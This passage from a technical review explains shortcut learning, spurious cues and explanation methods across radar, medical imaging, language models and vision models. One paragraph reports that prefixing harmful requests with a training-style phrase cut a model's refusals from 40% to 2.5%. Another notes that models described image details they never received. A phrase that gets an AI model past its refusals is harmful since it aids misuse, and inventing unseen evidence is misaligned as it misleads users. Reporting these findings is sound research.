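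Schumacher and colleagues gave the first warnings in 2004 and 2005, before modern neural networks. They showed that several methods for recognising vehicles in radar images scored well because the same ground appeared in the training and test images (Shaya, 2026, *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*). In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on the ground alone, and it identified over 40% of the vehicles without seeing them. Guessing would give 10%. In 2021, Belloni and colleagues blanked out parts of the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 27% without the vehicle, and almost as far, to 33%, without the ground. Part of that second fall may come from the blanking itself, since the classifier had never trained on images with parts missing.

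Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured how much networks trained on whole images relied on the ground around a vehicle. They divided each image into the vehicle, its radar shadow and the surrounding ground, and calculated each region's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. This is the average rise in the score for the correct vehicle when the region is restored to an image of faint noise, taken over all six orders in which the three regions can be restored one at a time. The ground made a substantial contribution in all eight networks, from 27% to 50% of the total. The network with the highest test accuracy (98.2%) also relied most on the ground, which contributed 50% while the vehicle contributed 27%. The exact shares depend on what fills the missing regions.

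A network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it because grassland varies in the height, density and moisture of its plants, all of which affect the radar echo. Li and colleagues found that the contrast in brightness between vehicle and ground differed between vehicle types, but was similar for each type in the training and test images. When they randomised the contrast, the ground contributed less to the networks' classifications, but the larger networks still used its texture.

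Shaya avoided the problem of unfamiliar holes by training one network on whole images, another on only a square around the vehicle, and a third on only the ground outside such a square. Shaya ran the same comparison on ATRNet-STAR, a newer dataset of 40 civilian vehicles in five settings, designed to be harder than MSTAR. The last column of the table shows the results for networks trained on images from sandstone and bare soil and tested on images from a factory, a city and woodland.

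| What the network saw | MSTAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, standard test | ATRNet-STAR, new settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle only | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

On MSTAR, the network that saw only the ground was given a frame 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image, yet it named the vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time. The ground therefore contained a usable cue, but this result doesn't prove that the network trained on whole images used it. The new settings give better evidence that it did, because there it did worse than the network that had never seen the ground, so the ground was misleading it. But hiding the ground recovered only 8 points. The vehicle-only network fell from 94.7% in the settings where it trained to 30.8% in the new ones, so most of the loss had other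 causes.

*Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer (2023)* reports that training on the vehicle alone gives clearly better recognition than training on the whole image. On the standard MSTAR test, however, Shaya found that the whole-image network did slightly better.

Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. Shaya repeated the tests with SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 radar images. It matched the ordinary network on whole MSTAR images, at 99.1%, but scored about 6 points higher when shown only the ground. It scored lower in the new settings, at 16.8%. Shaya suggests that general training on radar images may teach a network to model terrain especially well, but has not tested this.

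The viewing angle can also become a cue. Shaya trained networks on ATRNet-STAR images of all 40 vehicles at 15°, but left ten of them out of the training images at 60°. At 60°, the networks recognised only 9% of the test images of those ten vehicles and labelled 89.5% as one of the other 30. When no vehicle had training images at 60°, accuracy was 22.4%. The networks seem to have learned that an image taken at 60° must show one of the vehicles they had seen at that angle. An armed force with an incomplete library of enemy vehicle images could face the same problem.

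Unlike the network in the tank legend, these networks could recognise the vehicles themselves, at least in familiar conditions. They also differ in being research models trained on public data, so the studies do not show that any system in service has the fault.

Spurious cues also occur in data that people never look at. Some neural networks are used to identify which mobile app produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic, so that operators can manage the computer network or detect attacks. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier findings that such neural networks relied on timestamps in the data packets. The timestamps identified the app in particular datasets, but they stop being a useful cue when a device randomises or disables them.

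### Models trained without labels

Many developers now start from a foundation model, a large model trained once on a broad collection of data and then adapted to many tasks. Foundation models usually learn without labels such as a diagnosis. For example, CLIP, an image model from OpenAI, learned to match pictures from the internet with their captions. Even without labels, a model can pick up a spurious cue, because matching pictures to captions is also a task, and some features make it easier than others.

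Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, examined PubMedCLIP, a version of CLIP further trained on radiology images. They used it to build a COVID-19 detector, combining X-rays from the NIH with a public COVID-19 collection, as early developers had done. The detector's accuracy was 88.6%, averaged over people with and without the disease. In the test set, it wrongly flagged none of the 45 NIH images, but it wrongly flagged 10 of the 25 images (40%) of people without the disease from the COVID-19 collection. The 40% rate is uncertain because the sample is small, but the contrast with the NIH images is large.

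To find the reason, the researchers used a method that shows which parts of two images make a model treat them as similar. PubMedCLIP had matched pairs of COVID-19 X-rays largely by the lettering on them. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, from the team's institute, BIFOLD, explains that PubMedCLIP inherited this reliance on lettering from CLIP. Lettering in a picture often helps to find the right caption, so CLIP's training rewards attention to it. Any model built on CLIP may therefore start with the same weakness.

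Kauffmann and colleagues also measured the effect on ordinary photographs. A classifier built on CLIP sorted trucks into eight types with 85.0% accuracy. When they put the same kind of logo on every picture, so that it no longer helped to tell the types apart, accuracy fell to 80.5%. Two other models trained without labels, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, responded to the people in pictures of fish and largely ignored the fish. On pictures that all contained people, SimCLR's accuracy fell from 82.2% to 78.6% and Barlow Twins' from 83.1% to 75.6%. A comparable network trained with labels lost only 0.6 percentage points on the trucks and 2.0 on the fish. These losses are moderate, and the networks are small by current standards.

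The same study found a larger effect in factory inspection. A simple detector flagged defective products by comparing their photographs with photographs of good ones, and it relied partly on fine noise in the images. When the researchers switched to a better way of shrinking the images, which smooths out such noise, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

The researchers could repair both faults once they knew what to look for. Removing the internal features of CLIP that responded most to text brought accuracy on the trucks with logos back to 85.0%. Blurring the factory images before the detector saw them almost eliminated the loss there. Repairing a foundation model can benefit every later model built on it, whereas repairing one diagnostic tool leaves the others unchanged.

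### Sentence patterns in language models

Language models can rely on the form of a question as well as its meaning. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, a study from MIT, Northeastern University and Meta, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained a model that answered "France" both to "Where is Paris located?" and to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense but has the same sequence of parts of speech. If questions about geography usually follow one grammatical pattern in training, a model can learn to take that pattern as a cue to name a country.

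To test this, the researchers further trained three sizes of the open model OLMo-2 on 21,606 examples, in which each type of fact had its own grammatical pattern. The models were right 92% to 94% of the time with the usual pattern for a fact, but only 40% to 51% of the time with the pattern of a different type of fact. When the researchers kept the usual pattern but replaced words with their opposites, accuracy stayed at 90% or more, even though the meaning had changed. When they filled the pattern with random words, accuracy was only 13% to 24%, so the Paris example is an extreme case. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, did no better than the smallest, with 1 billion.

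In that experiment, the researchers put the cue into the training data themselves. The evidence on finished models is weaker. GPT-4o's accuracy at judging whether a message is positive or negative fell from 69% on patterns the researchers treated as familiar to 36% on those they treated as unfamiliar. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy did not fall. Shaib and colleagues call their results for these two models speculative because they don't know whether the models trained on the dataset in question. They also counted a pattern as familiar if the model had already answered correctly with it. Some of the difference therefore comes from the method, since a model that fails with one wording will often fail with a close variant.

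Sentence patterns can also affect safety. OLMo-2 refused 40% of 1,000 harmful requests, but only 2.5% when the requests were preceded by a phrase typical of the reasoning exercises in its training data, which contained no refusals. Phrases from mathematics exercises had mixed effects, often increasing refusals. The study did not test reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

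### Medical questions without the picture

The medical models in earlier tests mostly did one job, such as detecting pneumonia. Newer image-text models can answer almost any written question about an image, and the question's wording can reveal the answer. In the Microsoft Research study *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the images from multiple-choice questions published by two medical journals. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the *NEJM* questions, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on the *JAMA* questions.

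A model may reasonably score well without the image, because these questions describe the patient and a doctor would use the description too. The researchers therefore chose 175 *NEJM* questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Many just ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, while guessing would give 20%. Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had nearly the same results. The older GPT-4o got only 3% without the image, mainly because it declined to answer, as a doctor would want it to.

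The answer options were an important cue. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without the image fell to 20%, the same as guessing. It had presumably learned which answers tend to be right among certain alternatives, or memorized the questions, many of which are online. With the image, the same change raised its accuracy from 66% to 91%, because GPT-5 could use the image to rule out the unrelated options easily.

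Gu and colleagues also replaced the images in 40 questions with ones that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. A model that ignored the images would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero, so GPT-5 was responding to many of the new images. The researchers acknowledge that some of the new images may have been harder to read. When asked to explain their answers, some models described details of images they had never received.

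*MIRAGE (2026)* found the same pattern more widely. It divided each model's accuracy without images by its accuracy with them. The ratio was between 60% and 99% on six benchmarks, and higher on medical ones than on general ones. Lucky guesses raise this ratio, so a model that scores 80% with the image and guesses among four options without it would have a ratio of 31%. But guessing alone can't explain ratios of 60% or more on such questions.

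The comparison with guessing matters most for yes-or-no questions. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image (2026)* tested models on 2,548 questions about chest X-rays. Answering "no" every time scores 52.0%, and a language model that cannot process images scored 55.3%. Three models that can process images scored 58.2%, 65.0% and 68.8%. The best one clearly gained from the X-rays, but the weakest scored only about 3 points higher than the language model that could not use them.

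*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline (2026)* offers an explanation. Developers usually build image-text models around a language model with extensive earlier training. The language model can already answer many questions from the text, so the part that processes images has little to learn from. If the image is missing, the model in effect answers as if it had the most likely image for the question. Because images in the training data tend to show something notable, it may report a disease without any evidence. For 46% of the questions across ten subject areas, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly without the image. This count is generous because each question gets five chances. The benefit of having the image ranged from about 1 to 77 percentage points, depending on the subject area.

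Stronger models do make better use of images. *MedQA-MM (2026)* gave models only the answer options, then added the question and finally the image. The table shows the results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

| Model | Options only | Options and question | With the image too | Gain from the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 25.8% | 40.1% | 44.1% | 4.0 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31.6% | 54.2% | 60.6% | 6.4 points |
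| GPT-5.4 | 32.1% | 61.6% | 73.3% | 11.7 points |

The largest model gained almost three times as much from the image as the smallest, even though it had fewer wrong answers left to correct. The open Qwen3.5 models show the same trend, gaining 3.2, 5.8 and 7.6 points as size increases. Gu and colleagues also found that newer models did better even on their stricter tests, though they call the improvement modest. But the larger models also answered more questions without the image, so a hospital can't tell from a rising total score how much of the improvement comes from reading images. GPT-5.4 reached 84% of its full score without any images, though it is no longer OpenAI's newest model and its successors may gain more from them.

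## Why do models pass their tests and then fail in use?

A model can pass its test and fail in use because the test contains the same spurious cue as the training data, because the test cannot distinguish between models that work in different ways, or because training favours features that are easy to learn. These causes often act together. Other failures come from things that have little to do with cues, such as a badly lit clinic or a rule that an engineer wrote.

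### Tests that contain the cue

Developers usually create an internal test by setting aside a random part of their data, so a cue that matches the right answer in 98% of the training cases will match it in about 98% of the test cases too.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show how well a test on held-back images can hide a fault. They trained a network to recognise breast cancer metastases in microscope images from two hospitals, one of which produced pinker images. They chose 1,000 images so that knowing the hospital was enough to give the right diagnosis for 98% of them, and held back 200 for testing. The network got 198 of those 200 right. The two it got wrong were the only two for which the hospital indicated the wrong diagnosis. On 6,800 images in which the hospital gave no clue to the diagnosis,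 the network's accuracy was 55.3%, where guessing would give 50%.

An internal test can also lead a developer to choose the worse of two models. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) compares two COVID-19 detectors trained on X-ray collections of similar size. One collection was COVIDx, the public collection released with COVID-Net. The other came from Henry Ford Health in the United States, and its images with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals and months. The table gives each detector's AUC on its internal test and on three outside collections.

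| Training data | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia | US multi-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer with only the internal results would choose the COVIDx detector, which was much worse everywhere else. The Henry Ford detector's internal score looked mediocre but was a good predictor of its performance elsewhere. An external test exposed the difference here, but it cannot when the external data contain the same cue, as DeGrave and colleagues found with some cues to COVID-19.

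### Models that tie on the internal test

In the hospital marker example, the wrong rule scored best on the internal test. With underspecification, the models score equally well, so the developer has no grounds for choosing between them. For *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), a Google team led by Alexander D'Amour trained sets of models that differed only in the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

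One set contained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, the best and worst copies would differ by about half a point on the ordinary photographs and by about 11 points on the pixelated ones. Nobody could have told from the ordinary results which copy would be most accurate on the pixelated photographs.

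In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour and Heller (2021) report a similar pattern for a larger model, first trained on 300 million images, even though only the seed for its final stage of training varied. They also note that a network's result on one kind of damaged image may be a poor guide to its result on another, so a single extra test isn't enough to show that a network will work in use.

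The team found the same thing in medical models. Networks that detected diabetic eye disease about equally well on the standard test differed more when the images came from a type of camera absent from the training data. The seed had little effect on the overall accuracy of networks for skin conditions, but it affected their accuracy on particular skin types. In models that predict acute kidney injury from health records, underspecification affected how much a model relied on the patient's physiology and how much on signs of how the hospital was running.

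These experiments vary only things a developer would normally consider unimportant, so they are strong evidence that internal tests leave much of a model's behaviour undetermined. They don't show which features the individual image classifiers used. They also mean that a good external result applies to the trained model that was tested, not to the training method. If a company retrains its model, even with the same code and data, it has to repeat the external test.

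### Features that are easier to learn

When two features predict the answer equally well, training tends to favour the one that is easier to learn. This is called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested for it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, using images that joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck. Every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck, so a network could get every answer right using either half alone.

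The researchers trained networks on 50,000 of these double pictures. They swapped one half at a time for a random half from another picture, which broke its connection with the answer. The networks' performance fell to chance when the digits were swapped but hardly changed when the photographs were. The networks had learned to read the digits and ignored the vehicles.

Shah and colleagues also defined simplicity exactly, using artificial numerical data. A feature is simple if a boundary with few straight pieces can separate the classes. In the easiest case, all the positive examples lie above a single cut-off and all the negative ones below it. In a harder case, positive and negative examples alternate in five bands, which take four cut-offs to separate. In one dataset, the researchers added noise to the simple feature so that it allowed at most 95% accuracy, while each complex feature allowed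 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature. This goes further than the hospital example, because the hospital marker was the more accurate clue in the training data.

Combining several networks did not solve the problem, nor did adversarial training, which trains a network on examples altered to mislead it. But the problem may depend on how researchers train and examine the networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) studies the same digits and vehicles and reports that an approach built on the highest-ranked components of a network can find networks that do use the photographs.

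The effect is also less extreme with more natural images. In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures that combined photographed birds with separate backgrounds. They varied the share of training pictures with the "wrong" background for the bird, then tested the network on pictures of that kind.

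| Training pictures with the wrong background | Accuracy, landbirds on water | Accuracy, waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 84% |
| 25% | 95% | 74% |
| 5% | 78% | 46% |
| 0% | 34% | 22% |

The background gives no information about the bird when the share of counter-examples is 50%, but gives the right answer every time when it is 0%. A network that then used only the background would get every picture in the bottom row wrong. This network got 34% and 22% of them right, so it had also learned something about the birds, and its earlier training on ImageNet may have helped. Raising the share of counter-examples from 0% to just 5% more than doubled accuracy on both kinds of bird.

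Delzer and Bender's results also fit with simplicity bias. They trained one network to recognise smiles on pictures in which the strength of a watermark matched the answer 98% of the time, and another to recognise blond hair on pictures in which the person's sex matched the answer equally often. A watermark is easier to detect than a person's sex. On its worst combination of answer and cue, the first network was right 7.3% of the time, compared with 38.2% for the second. The tasks differ in other ways, so this comparison supports the explanation but doesn't prove it.

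### Failures with other causes

Google's eye-screening system had problems in Thai clinics mostly because of the conditions there. The system detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, and it had performed as well as specialists in earlier tests. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed its use in 11 clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and could get a result within minutes. Before, they had often waited weeks for a specialist to read the images.

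During the first six months, the system rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Its developers had set a high standard for image quality to avoid mistakes, but many clinics had no room that staff could darken for the photographs. Patients whose images were rejected had to visit a specialist elsewhere, even when the nurse thought the picture was readable. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting for results. The network's opacity mattered little, because explaining how it graded retinas would not have fixed the lighting or the internet connections. The researchers found these problems by watching and interviewing staff.

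Models simpler than neural networks can also fail in use. Epic, which makes health-record software, sold hospitals a score that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score used logistic regression, which multiplies facts about the patient by fixed weights, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues tested the score on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They found an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the chosen threshold, the score missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis (67%), although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

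The test did not show why the gap occurred, so a spurious cue may have contributed. People can read a logistic regression if they have its weights, but Epic treated the model as proprietary, which made it harder for outsiders to check. Wong and colleagues did not need the weights to discover that it worked poorly, because they could compare its scores with a record of which patients developed sepsis.

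In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the crash from the car's recorded data. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was moving into the car's path.

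The software detected that a collision was imminent 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to prevent hard braking after false alarms, and had disabled the carmaker's own emergency braking. The software was not designed to account for pedestrians outside crossings. The safety board found that the probable cause was the test driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by a mobile phone, and it criticised Uber's safety procedures.

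The classifier's opacity may explain why nobody could foresee the changing classifications, but it was not the deciding factor. Uber's engineers had written the rules for discarding positions and delaying braking, and could have read them before the crash. Safety reviewers who asked what would happen if the classification kept changing could have found the fault without explaining the classifier.

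### How to look for hidden cues

Testing for hidden cues requires more than an ordinary internal test. D'Amour and colleagues describe tests on separate subgroups, tests on shifted data (such as images from a new camera), and contrastive tests, which change one thing in a case and compare the outputs. All of these require someone to know what to separate or change.

A subgroup test compares only cases that share the suspected cue, as in the Warwick study of tumour biomarkers. It needs a record of the cue for every case and enough cases in each group. In most of Delzer and Bender's datasets, each rare group had only two images for choosing between models, so a model's accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Checking several cues at once makes the groups even smaller, which is a problem when the result has to support certification.

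Editing the cue, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the X-ray markers, gives more direct evidence. Le and colleagues edited images using the coloured charts that appear only beside benign moles, which Nauta's team had also tested. One network recognised 57% of malignant moles in images without a chart, but only 37% when the researchers pasted one in. The edit was easy, but the researchers had to know about the charts beforehand.

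Editing a disease into an X-ray is harder. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) built a tool that adds a named finding, such as fluid in the lungs, to a real chest X-ray while keeping the rest of the patient's anatomy. Two radiologists judged 93% of 800 edited images to be realistic. The researchers dropped two findings, emphysema and lung nodules, partly because the tool added them in only 76% and 70% of cases.

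They then added one finding at a time to X-rays with no recorded disease and fed the results to existing models that estimate the probability of many diseases at once. In every model they tested, adding one finding changed the estimates for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the estimate for hernia. In Ark+, the model least affected overall, adding a lung mass raised the estimates for the other findings by 20 to 58 percentile points. A model that responds like this may be detecting general illness instead of the particular disease.

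Some of the rise may be correct, because the tool often added an enlarged heart as well, in 35% to 50% of images for most findings. But a model might also respond to some trace of the editing that a radiologist can't see. Zhang and colleagues found that artificial X-rays from RoentGen, the image generator inside RoentMod, differed from real ones in contrast and, to a lesser degree, in sharpness. Those images were generated from scratch, while RoentMod edits real ones, and Cooke and colleagues found no major change in the overall distribution of brightness, though subtler traces could remain.

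Cooke and colleagues also used the edited images for training. On held-back images, the new model had a higher AUC for all six findings than a model trained on the same real X-rays alone. For pneumonia, the AUC rose from 0.678 to 0.746. On an outside collection from Spain, the gain for pneumonia was much smaller, from 0.664 to 0.675, and the result for lung masses got slightly worse. The training had also partly replaced one spurious cue with its opposite. The new model tended to underestimate one disease when another was present, probably because each edited image had only one added finding.

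### Checking the data before training

A developer can look for cues before having a model to test. Zhang and colleagues did this with networks they call shortcut detectives. They split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random into two groups and altered the contrast or sharpness of one group. Since no image showed disease, a network trained to tell the groups apart could do so only by that alteration. They then applied the trained network to collections of COVID-19 images. If it could separate the images with COVID-19 from those without, the two sets must have differed in contrast or sharpness.

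Before using the detectives, the researchers checked that the AUC was near 0.5 on the Henry Ford images, which they expected to be free of the problem, and near 1 when they inserted the cue on purpose. On COVIDx, the detective for sharpness had an AUC of 0.84 and the one for contrast had 0.81. On the collections from Wisconsin, Valencia and several US centres, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. Those collections may still contain other cues. DeGrave and colleagues had found that detectors trained on images from Valencia failed elsewhere, although they used a different selection of images.

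*Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, published by Nathan Drenkow and colleagues in npj Digital Medicine in 2026, describes G-AUDIT, a method for checking many possible cues together. The method comes from Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. For each recorded attribute, such as the patient's age, the hospital or the type of scanner, G-AUDIT measures how strongly the attribute is associated with the right answer and how easily a model could detect the attribute from the data. An attribute that scores high on both is a likely shortcut, as the hospital would be in Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study.

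The method can work on pictures, text and tables. The researchers applied it to skin images, to a task of finding stigmatising language in health records, and to data for predicting deaths in intensive care. It can check only attributes that somebody has recorded, so it would miss ink on a mole or bubbles around an insect unless somebody had first labelled the images for them. A high score shows only that a model could use the attribute. Someone still has to test whether it does, for example by editing the cue.

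### Testing cues in text

Software can do more of this work in text, because it can search for words and patterns directly. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a method that looks for possible cues and then tests whether a classifier uses them. A language model reads examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short rule that a program can run. The method keeps the patterns that go with the same answer in two separate parts of the data. A language model then rewrites sentences to remove the pattern while preserving their meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's output changes.

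They tried this on a task in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. One pattern in such data is that the word "never" is more common in sentences that contradict the first, although a sentence can contain it and still follow from the first. UNMASK selected ten patterns. Removing them showed that BERT, a language model from 2018, used nine, and that RoBERTa, a related model trained more extensively, used six. There was one pattern that neither model used, even though it raised the odds of a contradiction tenfold in the data.

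As a check, Ravuru and Srivastava ran the method on film reviews, where a model judges whether the opinion is positive or negative. Many words were associated with one answer, but these words express the opinion itself. The method could test 13 patterns and found none that the model used as a spurious cue. In an audit of 100 rewritten sentence pairs from the first task, 94 still had the right label.

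The researchers then used the confirmed patterns to retrain the models. On HANS, a test in which words shared by two sentences are misleading, the best method raised BERT's accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%, where guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa started at 74.5% and gained only 4.1 points. UNMASK can find cues without a person naming them, but only cues that fit an explicit rule. It would miss a writer's style or a subtle connection with the topic. An edit may also remove several patterns at once, so the measured change can overstate the effect of any one pattern.

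### How well the methods compare

Delzer and Bender compared five ways of correcting a network that relies on a cue. Medical developers often have little data, so they used small datasets. Most had 800 training images, with only 8 in each of the rare groups that contradicted the cue. One of the methods, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), retrains only the network's last layer on a balanced set of images. Group DRO retrains the whole network and gives more weight to the groups it handles badly. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC both look for the pattern of internal activity that goes with the cue. P-ClArC then removes that pattern, while RR-ClArC penalises the network for responding to it.

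The fifth method, Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation (CFKD), edits images to change the network's answer, and an expert then judges whether the right answer has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of answer and cue. For the first four methods, the researchers supplied the correct cue label for each image.

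| Task (cue) | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile (watermark) | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair (sex) | 72.7% | 73.1% | 73.0% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer (hospital) | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Ovarian follicle stage (size) | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets in the full comparison, but Bender helped to develop it. In place of a human expert, it also had a second network trained on balanced data, which a developer with a real cue would not have. DFR was at a disadvantage because the researchers did not give it the fresh images it normally uses. CFKD also failed on a second version of the cancer data with a weaker cue. Its accuracy stayed at 75.4%, while DFR's rose to 81.8%. No method removed the problem completely.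 Le and colleagues found that some parts of a network respond to both the cue and the real object, which may be why. When they disconnected the parts most focused on the coloured charts, accuracy on malignant moles with a chart rose only from 37% to 40%.

Finding the cue was harder than correcting for it. Delzer and Bender tried to get the cue labels by clustering heat maps, the technique that had exposed the photographer's tag in pictures of horses. It worked almost perfectly when the cue was the brightness of a plain background. But in one group of 30 smile pictures that it identified as contradicting the watermark cue, only 20% actually did. It produced no usable labels when the cue was a person's sex, and its labels were good enough for a full comparison on only five of the nine datasets. Fully automatic clustering almost never worked, so the researchers had to draw the groups by hand,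 and they had the advantage of knowing which cue to look for.

On the cancer images, the clustering picked out a black bar that appeared in some pictures, and on the hair images it often picked out the background colour. These may have been real additional cues, but the researchers had no labels to check them with. Wrong labels can also make a correction harmful. When the researchers used the clustered labels for the follicle images, RR-ClArC lowered the network's average accuracy from 72.5% to 68.8%.

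## What do explanation methods compute, and where do they break down?

Most explanation methods compute how a model's output would respond to a change in a pixel, a larger part of the input, an internal pattern or the training data. Methods based on different changes can give different scores for the same output, and a score that is right for one change may mislead about another. A more basic problem is that some heat maps barely depend on the model. The scores from Integrated Gradients and SHAP, two of the most popular methods, provably cannot guarantee on their own a better-than-chance answer about how a neural network responds to small changes in a feature.

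### Gradients

A gradient heat map reuses the calculation behind training. Training works out how the loss changes with each weight. The heat map shows how F, the network's score for one answer such as "pneumonia", changes with each pixel xᵢ:

∂F/∂xᵢ

If a pixel's gradient is large, a tiny change in the pixel would change the score a lot. Raw gradient maps tend to be noisy, so researchers have developed variants. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several of them. Gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the pixel's own value. SmoothGrad makes many copies of the picture, adds random noise to each, and averages the resulting maps. Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero as it works backwards through the network. GradCAM uses the gradient at the network's last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels, which gives a coarser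 map. Guided GradCAM multiplies the GradCAM map by the Guided Backpropagation map to add detail.

A gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes, so it can miss a feature that matters. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although the output would drop from 1 to 0 if x were 0. Similarly, a hospital marker might be so bright that making it slightly fainter would not change the output. The gradient there would be zero even if the whole diagnosis depended on the marker.

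### LIME

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*, makes larger changes and needs no access to the inside of the model. It first divides a text into words, or a picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random parts missing (in pictures, it greys out the patches) and runs the model on each copy. Finally, it fits a simple formula, g, which adds up one weight for each part that is present. LIME chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

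Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the model's output for the altered copy z, and π(z) gives more importance to copies that resemble the original. The user limits the number of parts in the formula so that a person can read it, and the weights on those parts are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on held-back messages. LIME gave high weights to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The test on held-back messages had not revealed this spurious cue.

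A simple formula can also fit badly. Ribeiro and colleagues note that if a model calls every sepia-toned picture "retro", the presence or absence of patches cannot explain why. If the model's output bends sharply even close to the input, there may be no simple formula that describes it faithfully. LIME can measure how well its formula fits and report that to the user. LIME also draws its copies at random, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns that LIME's explanations carry uncertainty that users should not overlook.

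### Dividing up the output

Integrated Gradients and SHAP both compare the network's output for an input with its output for a baseline, such as an all-black picture. They give each feature a score for its share of the difference, and the scores add up to exactly that difference, a property called completeness.

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x and averages the gradients along the way. It multiplies each average by the distance that the feature has moved:

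score of feature i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The number α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the function that flattens out, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half. The average gradient of 0.5 times the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, so the method attributes the whole rise to x. In practice, each explanation takes 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

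SHAP uses the Shapley value, as Li and colleagues did for radar images, and so averages each feature's effect over all the orders in which the features can be added. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, give the formula for a model with M features:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ F(S ∪ {i}) − F(S) ]

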